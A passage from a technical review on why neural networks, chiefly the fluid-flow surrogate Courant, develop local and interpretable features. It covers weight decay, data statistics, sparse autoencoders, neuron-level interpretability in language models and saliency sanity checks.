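All the rows predict the field perfectly, but the weight decay penalty is smallest at a weight of about 0.96. This optimum depends on how much the field varies, and is only 0.65 for a field of 0.1 and −0.1 with no offset. Weight decay would therefore favour a sharp division where the field differs strongly between the two sides and a blurred one where it hardly differs.

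Training can therefore favour concentrated attention even though the loss does not. This still doesn't favour locality itself, because "left" and "right" could be any two groups of points that the query can separate, however scattered.

The pressure may well have been too weak to matter in Courant. The squared penalty turns into a nuclear-norm penalty only as the two factors become balanced. In the simplest theory, decay shrinks the imbalance at twice the rate it shrinks a parameter. At PyTorch's default setting, about a quarter of the imbalance would therefore remain after training in the pipe model, and about three quarters in the pump model. With the much weaker decay used in the additional benchmarks, almost all of it would remain in both models.

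The image network of Lee, Kim and colleagues also developed local tokens, and no weight decay is listed for it, so decay is probably not the main cause in general. Turning decay off would not remove every hidden preference in training, since Kobayashi and colleagues cite work in which small starting weights alone led deep linear networks to low-rank solutions. Training Courant's cylinder model with decay coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 and comparing the effective number of tokens would show how much of the concentration comes from the optimiser.

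## Does locality come from the data?

A plain prediction loss does not generally favour local parts, and weight decay can favour concentrated attention without favouring nearby points. Locality could instead come from the training data. Researchers have tested this mostly on simple networks without tokens, anchors or Fourier features, where they can change the data and keep everything else the same.

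### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

An artificial neuron's receptive field is its input weights, arranged in the shape of the input image. The term comes from neuroscience. Around 1960, Hubel and Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond only to features in a small part of the visual field.

Two methods from the 1990s reproduced such local filters from photographs. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding (1996) approximates each piece of an image as a weighted sum of learned patterns. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty that keeps most of the weights near zero. Bell and Sejnowski (1997) used independent component analysis (ICA), which learns filters to make their outputs as statistically independent as possible. A common way to do this is to make each output's distribution as far from Gaussian as possible.

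The link between local filters and non-Gaussian data matters for the later experiments. A Gaussian distribution depends only on the mean of each pixel and the covariance, which describes how pairs of pixels vary together. Pairwise correlations can't fully describe a sharp edge, because it involves many pixels changing together. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied ICA and principal component analysis, which uses only the covariance, to 50,000 small photographs. Many of the ICA filters were local, while the principal components were waves across the whole image.

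Sparse coding and ICA get local filters by optimising sparsity or independence directly. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) point out in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* that these methods don't explain how local features could arise in a network without such an objective.

### Local receptive fields without a penalty

Ingrosso and Goldt designed a task in which this happens. They made images in three steps:

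1. Draw a 28 × 28 image of Gaussian noise in which nearby pixels have similar values. The correlations extend over about 2.8 pixels in one class of images and 5.6 in the other.
2. Multiply every pixel by a constant, called the gain, and apply a function that levels off at both ends. A high gain pushes most pixels towards one of two values, which creates light and dark patches with sharp edges.
3. Rescale the pixels so that each has a variance of 1.

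The images wrap around at the borders, so no position is special. Ingrosso and Goldt trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to tell the two classes apart, using the squared error and a new image at every step. Each hidden neuron received all 784 pixels through weights that started at random, while the output weights stayed fixed.

The network classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half of its neurons developed local receptive fields, and the other half developed waves that covered the image. In similar networks, the local fields together covered the input and closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

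For the control, Ingrosso and Goldt drew images from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the sharp-edged images, calculated after step 2. The same network was only slightly less accurate on the Gaussian images, but all its receptive fields were waves, and their inverse participation ratio stayed near zero throughout training.

The local fields also appeared late. In a one-dimensional version with 400 inputs and eight neurons, the test errors on the two kinds of data, averaged over 20 runs, were the same until roughly 40,000 training steps, then diverged as the weights began to localise. The network seems to learn pairwise correlations first and the structure of the edges later.

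Local fields were less stable when the output weights could also change. In a network with 20 hidden neurons, some fields became local early in training and then also developed waves. Two supplementary experiments used slight weight decay, but none is listed for the main experiment.

### Why a single neuron becomes local

Lufkin and colleagues worked out which property of the data matters, using a single neuron. Its output is w·x, the sum of the pixels x multiplied by their weights w, or zero if that sum is negative. The target is 1 for images with long-range correlations and 0 for the others. They assume that distant pixels are nearly independent, that no position is special, and that every image is as likely as its negative. The derivation has five steps:

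1. Expand the squared error. One part is the average square of the neuron's output. Because an image and its negative are equally likely, this is half the average of (w·x)², which depends only on the covariance.
2. The other part rewards a high output on the long-range images. It pushes the weight of pixel i by the average of xᵢ over these images, with xᵢ counted as zero whenever the neuron is off.
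3. Fix the value of pixel i. The neuron's input is then a sum of many weakly dependent terms. Early in training none of them dominates, so by the central limit theorem the sum is approximately Gaussian.
4. Use this Gaussian to calculate the probability that the neuron is on for each value of xᵢ. If the pixels have a variance of 1, the probability depends only on xᵢ and on aᵢ, the correlation between pixel i and the neuron's total input.
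5. Average over the possible values of xᵢ. The push on the weight is then proportional to φ(aᵢ), where φ(a) is the average of x·erf(x·a/√(2(1 − a²))) and erf is the error function, a smooth step from −1 to 1.

The weights therefore change at a rate proportional to

φ(a) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

where Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. The second term mainly limits the size of the weights, so their shape depends on φ. A pixel has a large aᵢ if the weights around it are large. If φ rises faster than in proportion to a, a neighbourhood with slightly larger weights grows disproportionately and pulls ahead of the rest. If φ is a straight line or levels off, no neighbourhood pulls ahead and the weights settle into waves.

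For small a, φ(a) is approximately √(2/π)·(a + (3 − κ)a³/6), where κ is the pixel's kurtosis. For a pixel with mean zero and variance 1, the kurtosis is the average of its fourth power. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and κ − 3 is called the excess kurtosis. The table compares the push on two pixels, one with twice the correlation of the other.

| Distribution of each pixel | Excess kurtosis | φ(0.4) | φ(0.8) | Ratio |
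|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | −2 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 2.4 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 2.0 |
| 0 five times in six, otherwise −2.45 or 2.45 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 1.4 |

The prediction is that a neuron becomes local if the excess kurtosis is negative enough, and doesn't if it is positive enough. Sharp-edged images have negative excess kurtosis because most of their pixels are close to one of two values.

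Lufkin and colleagues tested this on two families of data, with 30 random starts for each setting. The inverse participation ratio was close to 1 when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative and close to 0 when it was positive. The equation also predicted where a neuron would become local. In 26 of 28 runs with pixels of −1 and 1, the predicted peak was at the right pixel. The derivation covers only early training, because step 3 fails once a few weights dominate, but the location is usually settled by then.

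### When non-Gaussian data is not enough

Some strongly non-Gaussian data also fail to produce local fields. Lufkin and colleagues proved this for elliptical distributions, in which the contours of equal probability are ellipses, under a mild condition on the two covariance matrices. With such data, every weighted sum of the pixels has a distribution of the same shape, and the weights change only its width. The neuron's loss therefore depends on its weights only through that width, which can be calculated from the weights and the covariance. In tests on three such distributions, including one with infinite kurtosis, the weights differed from a sinusoid by less than 10%.

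The single-neuron rule held fairly well for larger networks. With ten hidden neurons and fixed output weights, the receptive fields were sharply local at an excess kurtosis of −0.93 and wave-like at 3.28. When the output weights could also change, positive excess kurtosis still gave waves. At an excess kurtosis of −1.17, three of the four fields shown were local, though less sharply than a single neuron's, and the fourth was a wave.

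ICA found local filters in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, where the theory predicts that the neuron would learn waves. ICA's objective rewards any departure from a Gaussian, whether the excess kurtosis is positive or negative. So an explicit objective like ICA's and ordinary training can both produce local features, but from different data.

### Pruning fully connected networks

Ingrosso and Goldt used images designed for their study. According to their review of earlier work, fully connected networks trained to classify real photographs develop convolutional structure only with pruning or a special penalty.

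Pellegrini and Biroli (2021), in *Sifting out the features by pruning*, applied iterative magnitude pruning to a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They trained it on 1.3 million photographs, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, in 1,000 categories. They then removed the 30% of weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained again. After many rounds, the remaining inputs to the most connected neurons were mostly close together. Accuracy rose from under 9% to over 12% with 99% of the weights removed.

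Pruning imposes sparsity even though it adds no term to the loss, so this result is weaker evidence that local features can form without sparsity pressure. But sparsity alone isn't enough to produce them, because removing the same number of weights at random gave no local structure.

Two further experiments show that the locality depended on what the network had learned. When Pellegrini and Biroli trained on a small fraction of the photographs, pruning no longer improved accuracy and the surviving connections looked random. They also merged the 1,000 categories into ten in two ways:

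| Ten new categories | Best accuracy before pruning | Surviving connections |
|---|---|---|
| By meaning, such as dogs or devices | Over 36% | Local |
| By an arbitrary numbering | 13% | Not local |

The photographs were the same in both cases, so the images alone did not determine whether local features emerged. The network also needed a task for which such features were useful. Pellegrini and Biroli suggest that it mainly memorised the training images when the categories were arbitrary.

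Redman and colleagues repeated the pruning with slightly smaller networks, training three on the photographs and three on a Gaussian copy as a control. Pruning produced local connections in the networks trained on the photographs and diffuse ones in those trained on the copy. The datasets matched less closely than in Ingrosso and Goldt's experiment because Redman and colleagues estimated the correlations among 1,024 pixels from only about 100 images per category and fitted each colour channel separately.

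They also calculated how removing each weight would change the kurtosis of the neuron's total input. On average, pruning removed weights in the round when removing them would make that input less Gaussian. For example, removing the eighth round's weights any earlier would have made the input more Gaussian. This suggests a feedback loop in which each round of pruning makes the neuron more sensitive to non-Gaussian structure, and the next round makes its connections more local.

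Redman and colleagues see a conflict with Lufkin and colleagues because their own local neurons had positive excess kurtosis. But they measured the kurtosis of each neuron's total input, whereas the single-neuron rule is about the kurtosis of individual pixels. In Ingrosso and Goldt's network, the kurtosis of the total input became negative as the weights localised. In the elliptical examples, it can be infinite without any locality, so it is a poor guide to locality on its own.

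### Attention that learns which patches belong together

Courant uses attention, for which Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) prove a related theorem in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*. They study images cut into patches, with the patches divided into hidden sets. In each image, every patch in one set carries the correct label, +1 or −1. In the other sets, a few patches carry +1 or −1 at random, and the rest carry only noise.

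Adding up all the patches often gives the wrong answer. Suppose the four patches of the informative set each carry +1, and three other sets each contain two patches with −1. The total is 4 − 6 = −2, which has the wrong sign. If the network instead sums each set separately, cubes each sum and adds the cubes, it gets 64 − 8 − 8 − 8 = 40, which has the right sign. But this works only if the network groups together the patches that belong to the same set.

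The simplified transformer has one attention layer whose scores depend only on the patches' positions, followed by a nonlinear step like the cube. Jelassi and colleagues prove that gradient descent on an ordinary classification loss teaches it the sets:

1. The network first learns to recognise the feature that carries +1 or −1. This isn't enough to classify the images, because the random patches outnumber the informative ones.
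2. The attention scores then start to change. Patches in the same set agree whenever that set is informative, so the scores between them grow much faster than the scores between different sets.
3. With the patches grouped, the network relies more strongly on the feature and the error falls close to zero.

After training, each patch gives its highest scores to the members of its own set. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a transformer could classify the images just as well even if no patch did this. Training therefore produced the grouped solution even though others would have worked.

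The sets in the theorem don't have to be local. To test this, Jelassi and colleagues cut small photographs into blocks of 2 × 2 pixels and shuffled the blocks the same way in every image. A vision transformer was as accurate as before, while convolutional networks did much worse. The similarities between the transformer's learned position vectors looked scattered, but became local patches again when the researchers reversed the shuffle. The transformer had grouped blocks by their statistics, and in ordinary photographs statistically related blocks are usually neighbours.

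Structure in the labels alone did not produce the same result. When a small convolutional network labeled patches of independent Gaussian noise, a one-layer transformer reached a low test error, but its position vectors showed no trace of the convolutional pattern. Like the fully connected networks, the transformer predicted well without revealing the structure of the task.

### When pairwise correlations are enough

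More recent work on image generators seems to contradict the Gaussian controls. A diffusion model generates images by repeatedly removing noise, and it cleans up each pixel using mostly the pixels nearby. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, found similar locality in the best possible linear denoiser, which uses only the mean and covariance of the images. They conclude that the locality comes from correlations in the data, whereas earlier work had attributed it to convolutional layers.

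A case with two pixels shows how this works. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and the noise also has a variance of 1. The best linear estimate of the first pixel multiplies the two noisy values by these weights:

| Correlation between the pixels | Weight on the first pixel | Weight on the second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

A denoiser uses one pixel to estimate another only if the two are correlated, however far apart they are. In varied photographs, correlation falls with distance, so the denoiser is local. But for a collection of centred portraits, *Locality in Image Diffusion Models* found that the models' sensitivity followed non-local correlations, such as those between the two eyes. The researchers could also make the model depend on distant pixels in any pattern they chose by imperceptibly changing the training images.

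These results are compatible with the Gaussian controls because the denoiser has a separate output for each pixel, so each output's position is fixed in advance. The covariance only has to determine how far around that pixel useful information extends. A hidden neuron has no assigned position, and with Gaussian data, nothing in the covariance favours a field centred in one place over a wave across the whole image.

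Courant predicts the field at specified positions and ties its tokens to anchors, so it may not need non-Gaussian data to become local. But its tokens are hidden components that could divide the field in many ways.

Distant points in a periodic wake are strongly correlated, as they are in the portraits. If pairwise correlations determined the shape of Courant's contributions, the cylinder wake could well produce wide ones. Its contributions were compact, which suggests that something besides pairwise correlations also shapes them.

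### A Gaussian control for fluid flow

Local features don't require Courant's architecture, since fully connected networks without attention, tokens or anchors can learn them. In Ingrosso and Goldt's control, the same network learned only waves from Gaussian data, so their architecture and loss were not sufficient to produce local features. Neither result shows that the data caused the locality in Courant, whose architecture links tokens to places much more strongly. The experiments also measure where a neuron receives its input, while the claim about Courant concerns where a token contributes to the output.

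The single-neuron theory can't show whether locality comes from the data for a wake either, because it assumes that distant points are nearly independent and that no position is special. Neither is true behind a cylinder. A velocity that oscillates as a pure sine wave has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, which would favour local fields if those assumptions held.

A direct test would train the same surrogate on Gaussian fields. The easiest place to start is AROMA, the surrogate whose tokens had local effects on Burgers' equation. Those periodic snapshots with sharp shocks closely resemble Ingrosso and Goldt's one-dimensional data. The control would work as follows:

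1. Calculate the mean at each point and the covariance between every pair of points in the training snapshots.
2. Draw the same number of new snapshots from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and covariance. This removes the shocks but keeps the pairwise correlations.
3. Train AROMA's encoder and decoder on the new snapshots with the same settings.
4. Repeat the token-replacement test on both models, and compare how widely the changes spread.

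For Courant's cylinder flow, the copy would also have to preserve correlations over time, because the model predicts how the flow develops. The cylinder's size and position vary, so each simulation would need its own copy. A convenient way to make one would be to apply proper orthogonal decomposition, keep the average flow and the modes, and replace the modes' coefficients with Gaussian time series that have the same correlations.

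The copy would still have zero velocity at the wall and conserve the volume of fluid, because every mode does, and so does any weighted sum of modes. But it would not obey the nonlinear equation of motion. For a perfectly periodic wake, every copy would keep the shedding frequency, but the strength of the oscillation would vary randomly between copies. The faster oscillations that shape the vortices would also lose their fixed timing relative to the main oscillation.

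If Courant's contributions were just as compact on the copies, locality would not depend on the detailed shape of the vortices, and the architecture or the pairwise correlations would more likely be the cause. If the contributions became much wider, the non-Gaussian structure of the flow would be at least partly responsible. Some locality would probably remain even then, because Courant's Fourier features and anchors can favour nearby tokens whatever the data. Separating the effect of the architecture from that of the pairwise correlations would require a further test that scrambles the positions of the field's values.

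## Are local features also understandable?

An engineer can learn from a component's locality where it acts, but not what it does there. A component can be local or readable without being both.

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), a classical way of analysing flows, produces components, called modes, that are readable but not local. Like proper orthogonal decomposition, it builds a field from modes that cover the whole region, but each DMD mode also has its own frequency and growth rate. Kumar and colleagues describe both methods as interpretable by construction. If a DMD mode has a frequency of 0.022 cycles per second and neither grows nor decays, an engineer can call it "the vortex shedding" and correctly predict that its pattern will have the opposite sign 23 seconds later.

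*Sparse probes and murky physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) describes features that are local but hard to understand in Walrus, a large surrogate trained on 19 kinds of physical simulation. Some were active only in small, noisy-looking patches, and a feature's pattern could change completely from one time step to the next. An engineer could mark such a feature on a plot of the flow but couldn't predict where it would appear next.

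### What a useful description has to do

For an engineer, a component is readable if a short description correctly predicts its behaviour in cases that weren't used to write the description. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers originally wanted to understand language models partly to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. For a surrogate, an unexpected situation is a new shape or flow speed, where its errors are likely to be largest.

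Kumar and colleagues describe one Courant token as pinned to the cylinder's boundary layer. The description fits the pictures, but so do others, and they make different predictions for other cylinders. At a given flow speed, a smooth boundary layer's thickness grows roughly with the square root of the cylinder's diameter. For a cylinder four times as wide, the predictions are:

| Description of the token | Change in the width of its region |
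|---|---|
| Covers points within a fixed distance of the wall | None |
| Follows the boundary layer | About 2 times as wide |
| Covers a ring in proportion to the cylinder | 4 times as wide |

The cylinders in Kumar and colleagues' data have radii from 0.75 to 4 metres, so this test would need no new simulations. Because token numbers don't match between simulations, the researchers would have to find the token again in each one, for example by choosing the token with the most weight at the wall.

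### Sparse autoencoders on a fluid surrogate

The main alternative to building a readable surrogate is to train an ordinary one and then use a sparsity penalty to look for readable features inside it. *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (Hu and Liu, 2025) does this for flow around a cylinder. Its surrogate, MeshGraphNet, stores a vector of 128 numbers at every mesh point and updates it nine times using the vectors of neighbouring points. A small network then turns each point's vector into a prediction for the next time step. The surrogate is trained only on squared error.

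Hu and Liu froze this surrogate and trained a sparse autoencoder on its vectors:

1. The encoder turns each 128-number vector h into 1,024 features z, and sets negative ones to zero.
2. The decoder reconstructs the vector as a weighted sum of 1,024 learned directions, with the features as weights.
3. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the features, |ĥ − h|² + λΣ|zₖ|, with λ = 0.0003.

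The autoencoder processes each mesh point separately and its penalty does not depend on distances between points, so its loss does not favor local features. If a feature is active in only one part of the flow, that locality must come from the surrogate's own vectors.

Hu and Liu ranked the features by measures such as their average size, then marked the 100 mesh points where a feature was most active. They show three features that occupied separate parts of the flow, and report finding boundary-layer separation, wall effects and wake vortices. But the top 100 points would look like a patch for almost any smoothly varying feature, even one nearly as active everywhere else.

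They also tested whether the features pointed to vortices. At each time step, they took the 10% of points with the highest vorticity (local spin) as the correct answer. They then added up the activity of the highest-ranked features at each point and selected the points with the highest totals.

| How the points were selected | Share of selected points that were correct | Share of correct points found |
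|---|---|---|
| Sparse features ranked by variance or average size | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Sparse features ranked by entropy | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Length of the original vector | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Principal components | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The sparse features did only slightly better than the length of the original vector, which can be computed without an autoencoder. The entropy ranking only tied with the vector's length, although the paper's text says every version of the autoencoder beat the alternatives. Because the test adds up many features, it can't show whether any one of them has a physical meaning.

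### Testing a feature by changing it

A stronger test is to change a feature and check whether the surrogate's output changes as its description implies. Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, tried this on the same kind of surrogate. Surrogates often predict realistic vortices that gradually fall out of step with the real flow, and the researchers wanted to correct the timing without retraining:

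1. They looked for pairs of features that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine.
2. They split each feature's pattern over the mesh into eight spatial modes, each with a coefficient that varies in time.
3. They rotated the paired coefficients by an angle, which moves the oscillation forward or back in time without changing its strength.
4. They converted the altered features back into the surrogate's vectors and let the frozen surrogate produce the velocities.

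Hu and colleagues aimed to shift the predicted flow by eight frames, about a third of a shedding cycle. They did the same with principal components and with the surrogate's raw numbers. They also tried simpler changes to single sparse features.

| Change | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|
| Rotate pairs of sparse features | 26.1% |
| Rotate pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotate pairs of raw numbers | 4.1% |
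| Add a constant to single sparse features | 0.0% |
| Multiply single sparse features by a constant | −118.6% (error more than doubled) |
| Hold single sparse features at a constant | −494.1% (error rose almost sixfold) |

If a pair of features represents the vortex shedding, rotating the pair should shift the wake in time, and to some extent it did. An engineer can name the pair here, but not either feature alone. The pair also doesn't have to be very local, because the researchers find it by averaging each feature over the whole mesh, though they prefer pairs active in the same places.

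The correction was still weak, reducing the typical error from 115% of the target's own size to 99%. Hu and colleagues also fitted the rotation angles to the target, with eight adjustable numbers per pair, and chose the number of pairs on the same simulation they used for the final score. It is odd that multiplication made the error worse, since a well-tuned multiplier should do no worse than multiplying by 1, which would have left the error unchanged.

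Sparsity may not fully explain the advantage over principal components either. The 1,024 features gave 64 times as many possible pairs to choose from as the 128 components did. The features also weren't very sparse. Although about 87.6% of them were zero at any time, an average of 127 were active per mesh point, almost as many as the 128 numbers they replace.

### Sparse features in a larger physics model

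Rosenfeld and Sonnewald applied a sparse autoencoder with a stricter limit to Walrus, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The autoencoder had 22,528 features but allowed only 32 to be active at a time. Following MacMillan and Ouellette, who applied sparse autoencoders to weather forecasting in 2025, they studied a single layer in the middle of the network. They used simulations of layers of fluid sliding past each other, where the boundaries between layers roll up into vortices.

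To find physically meaningful features, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared each feature's total activity over time with the flow's enstrophy, the squared vorticity summed over the whole region. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85. When they shuffled the enstrophy values in time, 99% of correlations were below 0.30. With the real values, about 10% of all the features exceeded that threshold. They conclude that enstrophy does not distinguish well between features.

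The paper's equations suggest why. Enstrophy can only fall in a two-dimensional flow with no outside forcing and periodic boundaries. A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so any feature whose total activity fell steadily would have a correlation of 1 with enstrophy, whatever the feature represented. Shuffling the time steps to set the threshold removes this shared trend, so the threshold is too easy to pass.

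A description of a feature written for one flow often did not fit another, even though the autoencoder's training had enforced sparsity. One feature was active along the right-hand side of a channel between two layers, and it behaved somewhat similarly in a simulation with a fifth of the viscosity. Another looked similar in the first snapshot but then disappeared. In a third simulation, where a dye carried by the fluid spread twice as fast, even the top features formed no coherent pattern.

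### What each approach costs

Courant's contributions add up exactly to the predicted field. A sparse autoencoder's features only approximately reconstruct a surrogate's internal vectors. MeshGraphNet also passes those vectors through a nonlinear network, so its predicted velocity is not a sum of one term per feature. Sparse autoencoders can also find plausible features in networks with random weights, so finding such features doesn't show that the surrogate learned them.

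Training an autoencoder on a frozen surrogate leaves the surrogate's predictions unchanged, so an engineer can start with whichever surrogate is most accurate. For Kumar and colleagues' cylinder flow, the engineer would have chosen MeshGraphNet, which had an error of 0.13 compared with Courant's 0.17. But MeshGraphNet had more than twice Courant's error on the branched pipe and ran out of memory on the pump.

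Neither approach has yet produced descriptions of a fluid surrogate's parts that researchers have shown to predict behaviour on new flows. Researchers have tested how architecture affects readability much more directly in language models.

### Changing only the activation function

In a transformer language model, the activation function normally acts on each hidden neuron's input separately. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced it with the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which multiplies each input by its softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer:

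SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

With four neurons, SoLU turns the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) into (3.8, 0, 0, 0), and (3, 3, 0, 0) into (1.4, 1.4, 0, 0). A concept that uses one neuron keeps 95% of its size, while one spread across two neurons keeps 48%. The architecture therefore favours one neuron per concept, without any penalty in the loss.

Evaluators looked at the text that most activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, and the model predicted text as well as before.

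However, SoLU on its own made predictions worse, so Elhage and colleagues added a normalisation step that subtracts the average of the neurons' values and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (3, 3, 0, 0) and (1.4, 1.4, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1), which undoes SoLU's effect on the shared concept. The network can therefore still spread a concept over several neurons, using weak activations that people looking at the strongest ones would miss. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and experimental evidence that SoLU hides some features this way instead of removing them.

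Courant's decoder leaves room for something similar, because tokens with small attention weights can still make large contributions.

### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

The case for sparse dictionaries rests on neurons that appear to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. If a network mixes concepts this way, people need a second model to separate them.

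*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged this conclusion. When Cammarata and others first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. With the same model size and training data, but with architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by up to a factor of 300 and found them all broadly readable. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, instead of mixing unrelated ones.

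This is the most direct evidence that architecture can make a network's parts readable without a sparsity penalty. It comes from an object-recognition network, where a neuron's role often has an everyday name, whereas fewer parts of a fluid flow have such names.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and people don't yet understand 2–4%. These figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 90% because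 the models, tools and criteria have all changed since.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron in a related model, and another model used it for three tasks:

- **Detection:** It predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
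- **Simulation:** It predicted the neuron's strong activations word by word. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.
- **Writing:** It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word fragments.

Random text is an easy comparison, because even a description as vague as "American places" would pick out most passages that activate a neuron for Colorado. The simulation is a harder test and is close to what an engineer would need from a surrogate. The descriptions work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

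### Looking at what a neuron contributes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output, whereas most earlier work examined what makes them fire. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's internal state. Shone and Dunlap translated these vectors into concepts with the J-lens, a tool that averages derivatives over many positions in a text. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

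One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to John the Gospel writer. These inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the name John in both cases. Its contribution is simple, although a list of its inputs would make it look like a mixture.

The 1% figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since a neuron can contribute one concept at a time and still serve different functions at different times. The 1% figure also depends on the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy derivatives at some positions distort the J-lens's average, and describe an improved version.

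A Courant token contributes its value scaled by an attention weight, just as a neuron contributes a fixed vector scaled by its activation. A token active in two distant places could likewise have one simple role, such as slowing the fluid beside every wall. The shape of its region alone would not reveal that role.

### What sparse dictionaries still offer

Even if each neuron has a readable description, explaining one predicted word can require more descriptions than anyone could read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons 23 open models need for each word or word fragment if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This problem is much smaller in Courant, which has at most 256 tokens.

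Dictionaries don't necessarily give shorter explanations, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

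The case for using sparse dictionaries is stronger for the vectors that Hu and Liu studied than for neurons. The findings about neurons concern hidden units that each pass through a nonlinear function, which gives every unit a distinct role. The 128 numbers at a MeshGraphNet mesh point, like the 128 in a Courant token, are the output of a layer, and the next layer can mix them in any way, so there is less reason to expect each number to mean something by itself.

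But MeshGraphNet also has hidden neurons inside the small networks that update its vectors. Researchers could use one set of flows to write descriptions of these neurons and of Hu and Liu's sparse features. They could then compare how well the two sets of descriptions predict activity on cylinders of other sizes. If the neuron descriptions predicted as well, a fluid surrogate trained only on squared error would already have readable parts, and the penalty would be unnecessary.

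## What evidence separates learned structure from an artefact?

Three explanations fit the pictures that Kumar and colleagues published. Attention may be much more diffuse than it looks. It may be local only because Courant's anchors and Fourier features make it so, whatever the network learns. Or training may have shaped the tokens' regions to follow the flow. Researchers studying image networks, language models and models of the brain have faced similar ambiguities, and their disputes suggest tests for Courant. Most would take little computing time, since training Courant once on all three flow problems takes about 14 hours on a single graphics processor.

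### Scores for all the tokens

The tests need numbers to compare. These should cover every token, because choosing the eight largest contributions can favour compact ones. They should also stay the same when a constant moves between the token values and the offset, since this changes the contributions but not the field. Three scores meet both conditions:

- **Effective number of tokens:** how many tokens share each point, calculated separately for each head.
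- **Attention distance:** the average distance from a point to the tokens' anchors, weighted by attention. On a square with sides of length 1 and 64 evenly spaced anchors, equal weights give about 0.52. Giving all the weight to the nearest anchor gives about 0.05.
- **Spread of effect:** how far from a token's region the predicted field changes when another token vector replaces it.

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) needs a correction on fluid meshes, because they are finer near walls. Suppose two attention weights cover equal areas evenly, but one area contains 100 mesh points and the other 10. Their IPRs are 0.01 and 0.1, although they are equally compact in space. Weighting each point by the area of its mesh cell removes the difference.

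### Comparing with an untrained network

A saliency map colours the pixels of an image by how much they supposedly influenced a network's answer. An edge detector can outline an object without using the network, so a map that outlines the object may not depend on the network either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed replacing the network's weights with random ones and making the map again. Researchers can randomise all the layers at once, each layer separately, or cumulatively from the output layer down. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

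According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's parameters or its training data. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows a bird still visible in another method's map after the weights in several blocks of layers were replaced with random ones.

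Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a map could change simply by becoming noisier. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the maps show what the network uses. The low similarity shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still be wrong about which pixels matter.

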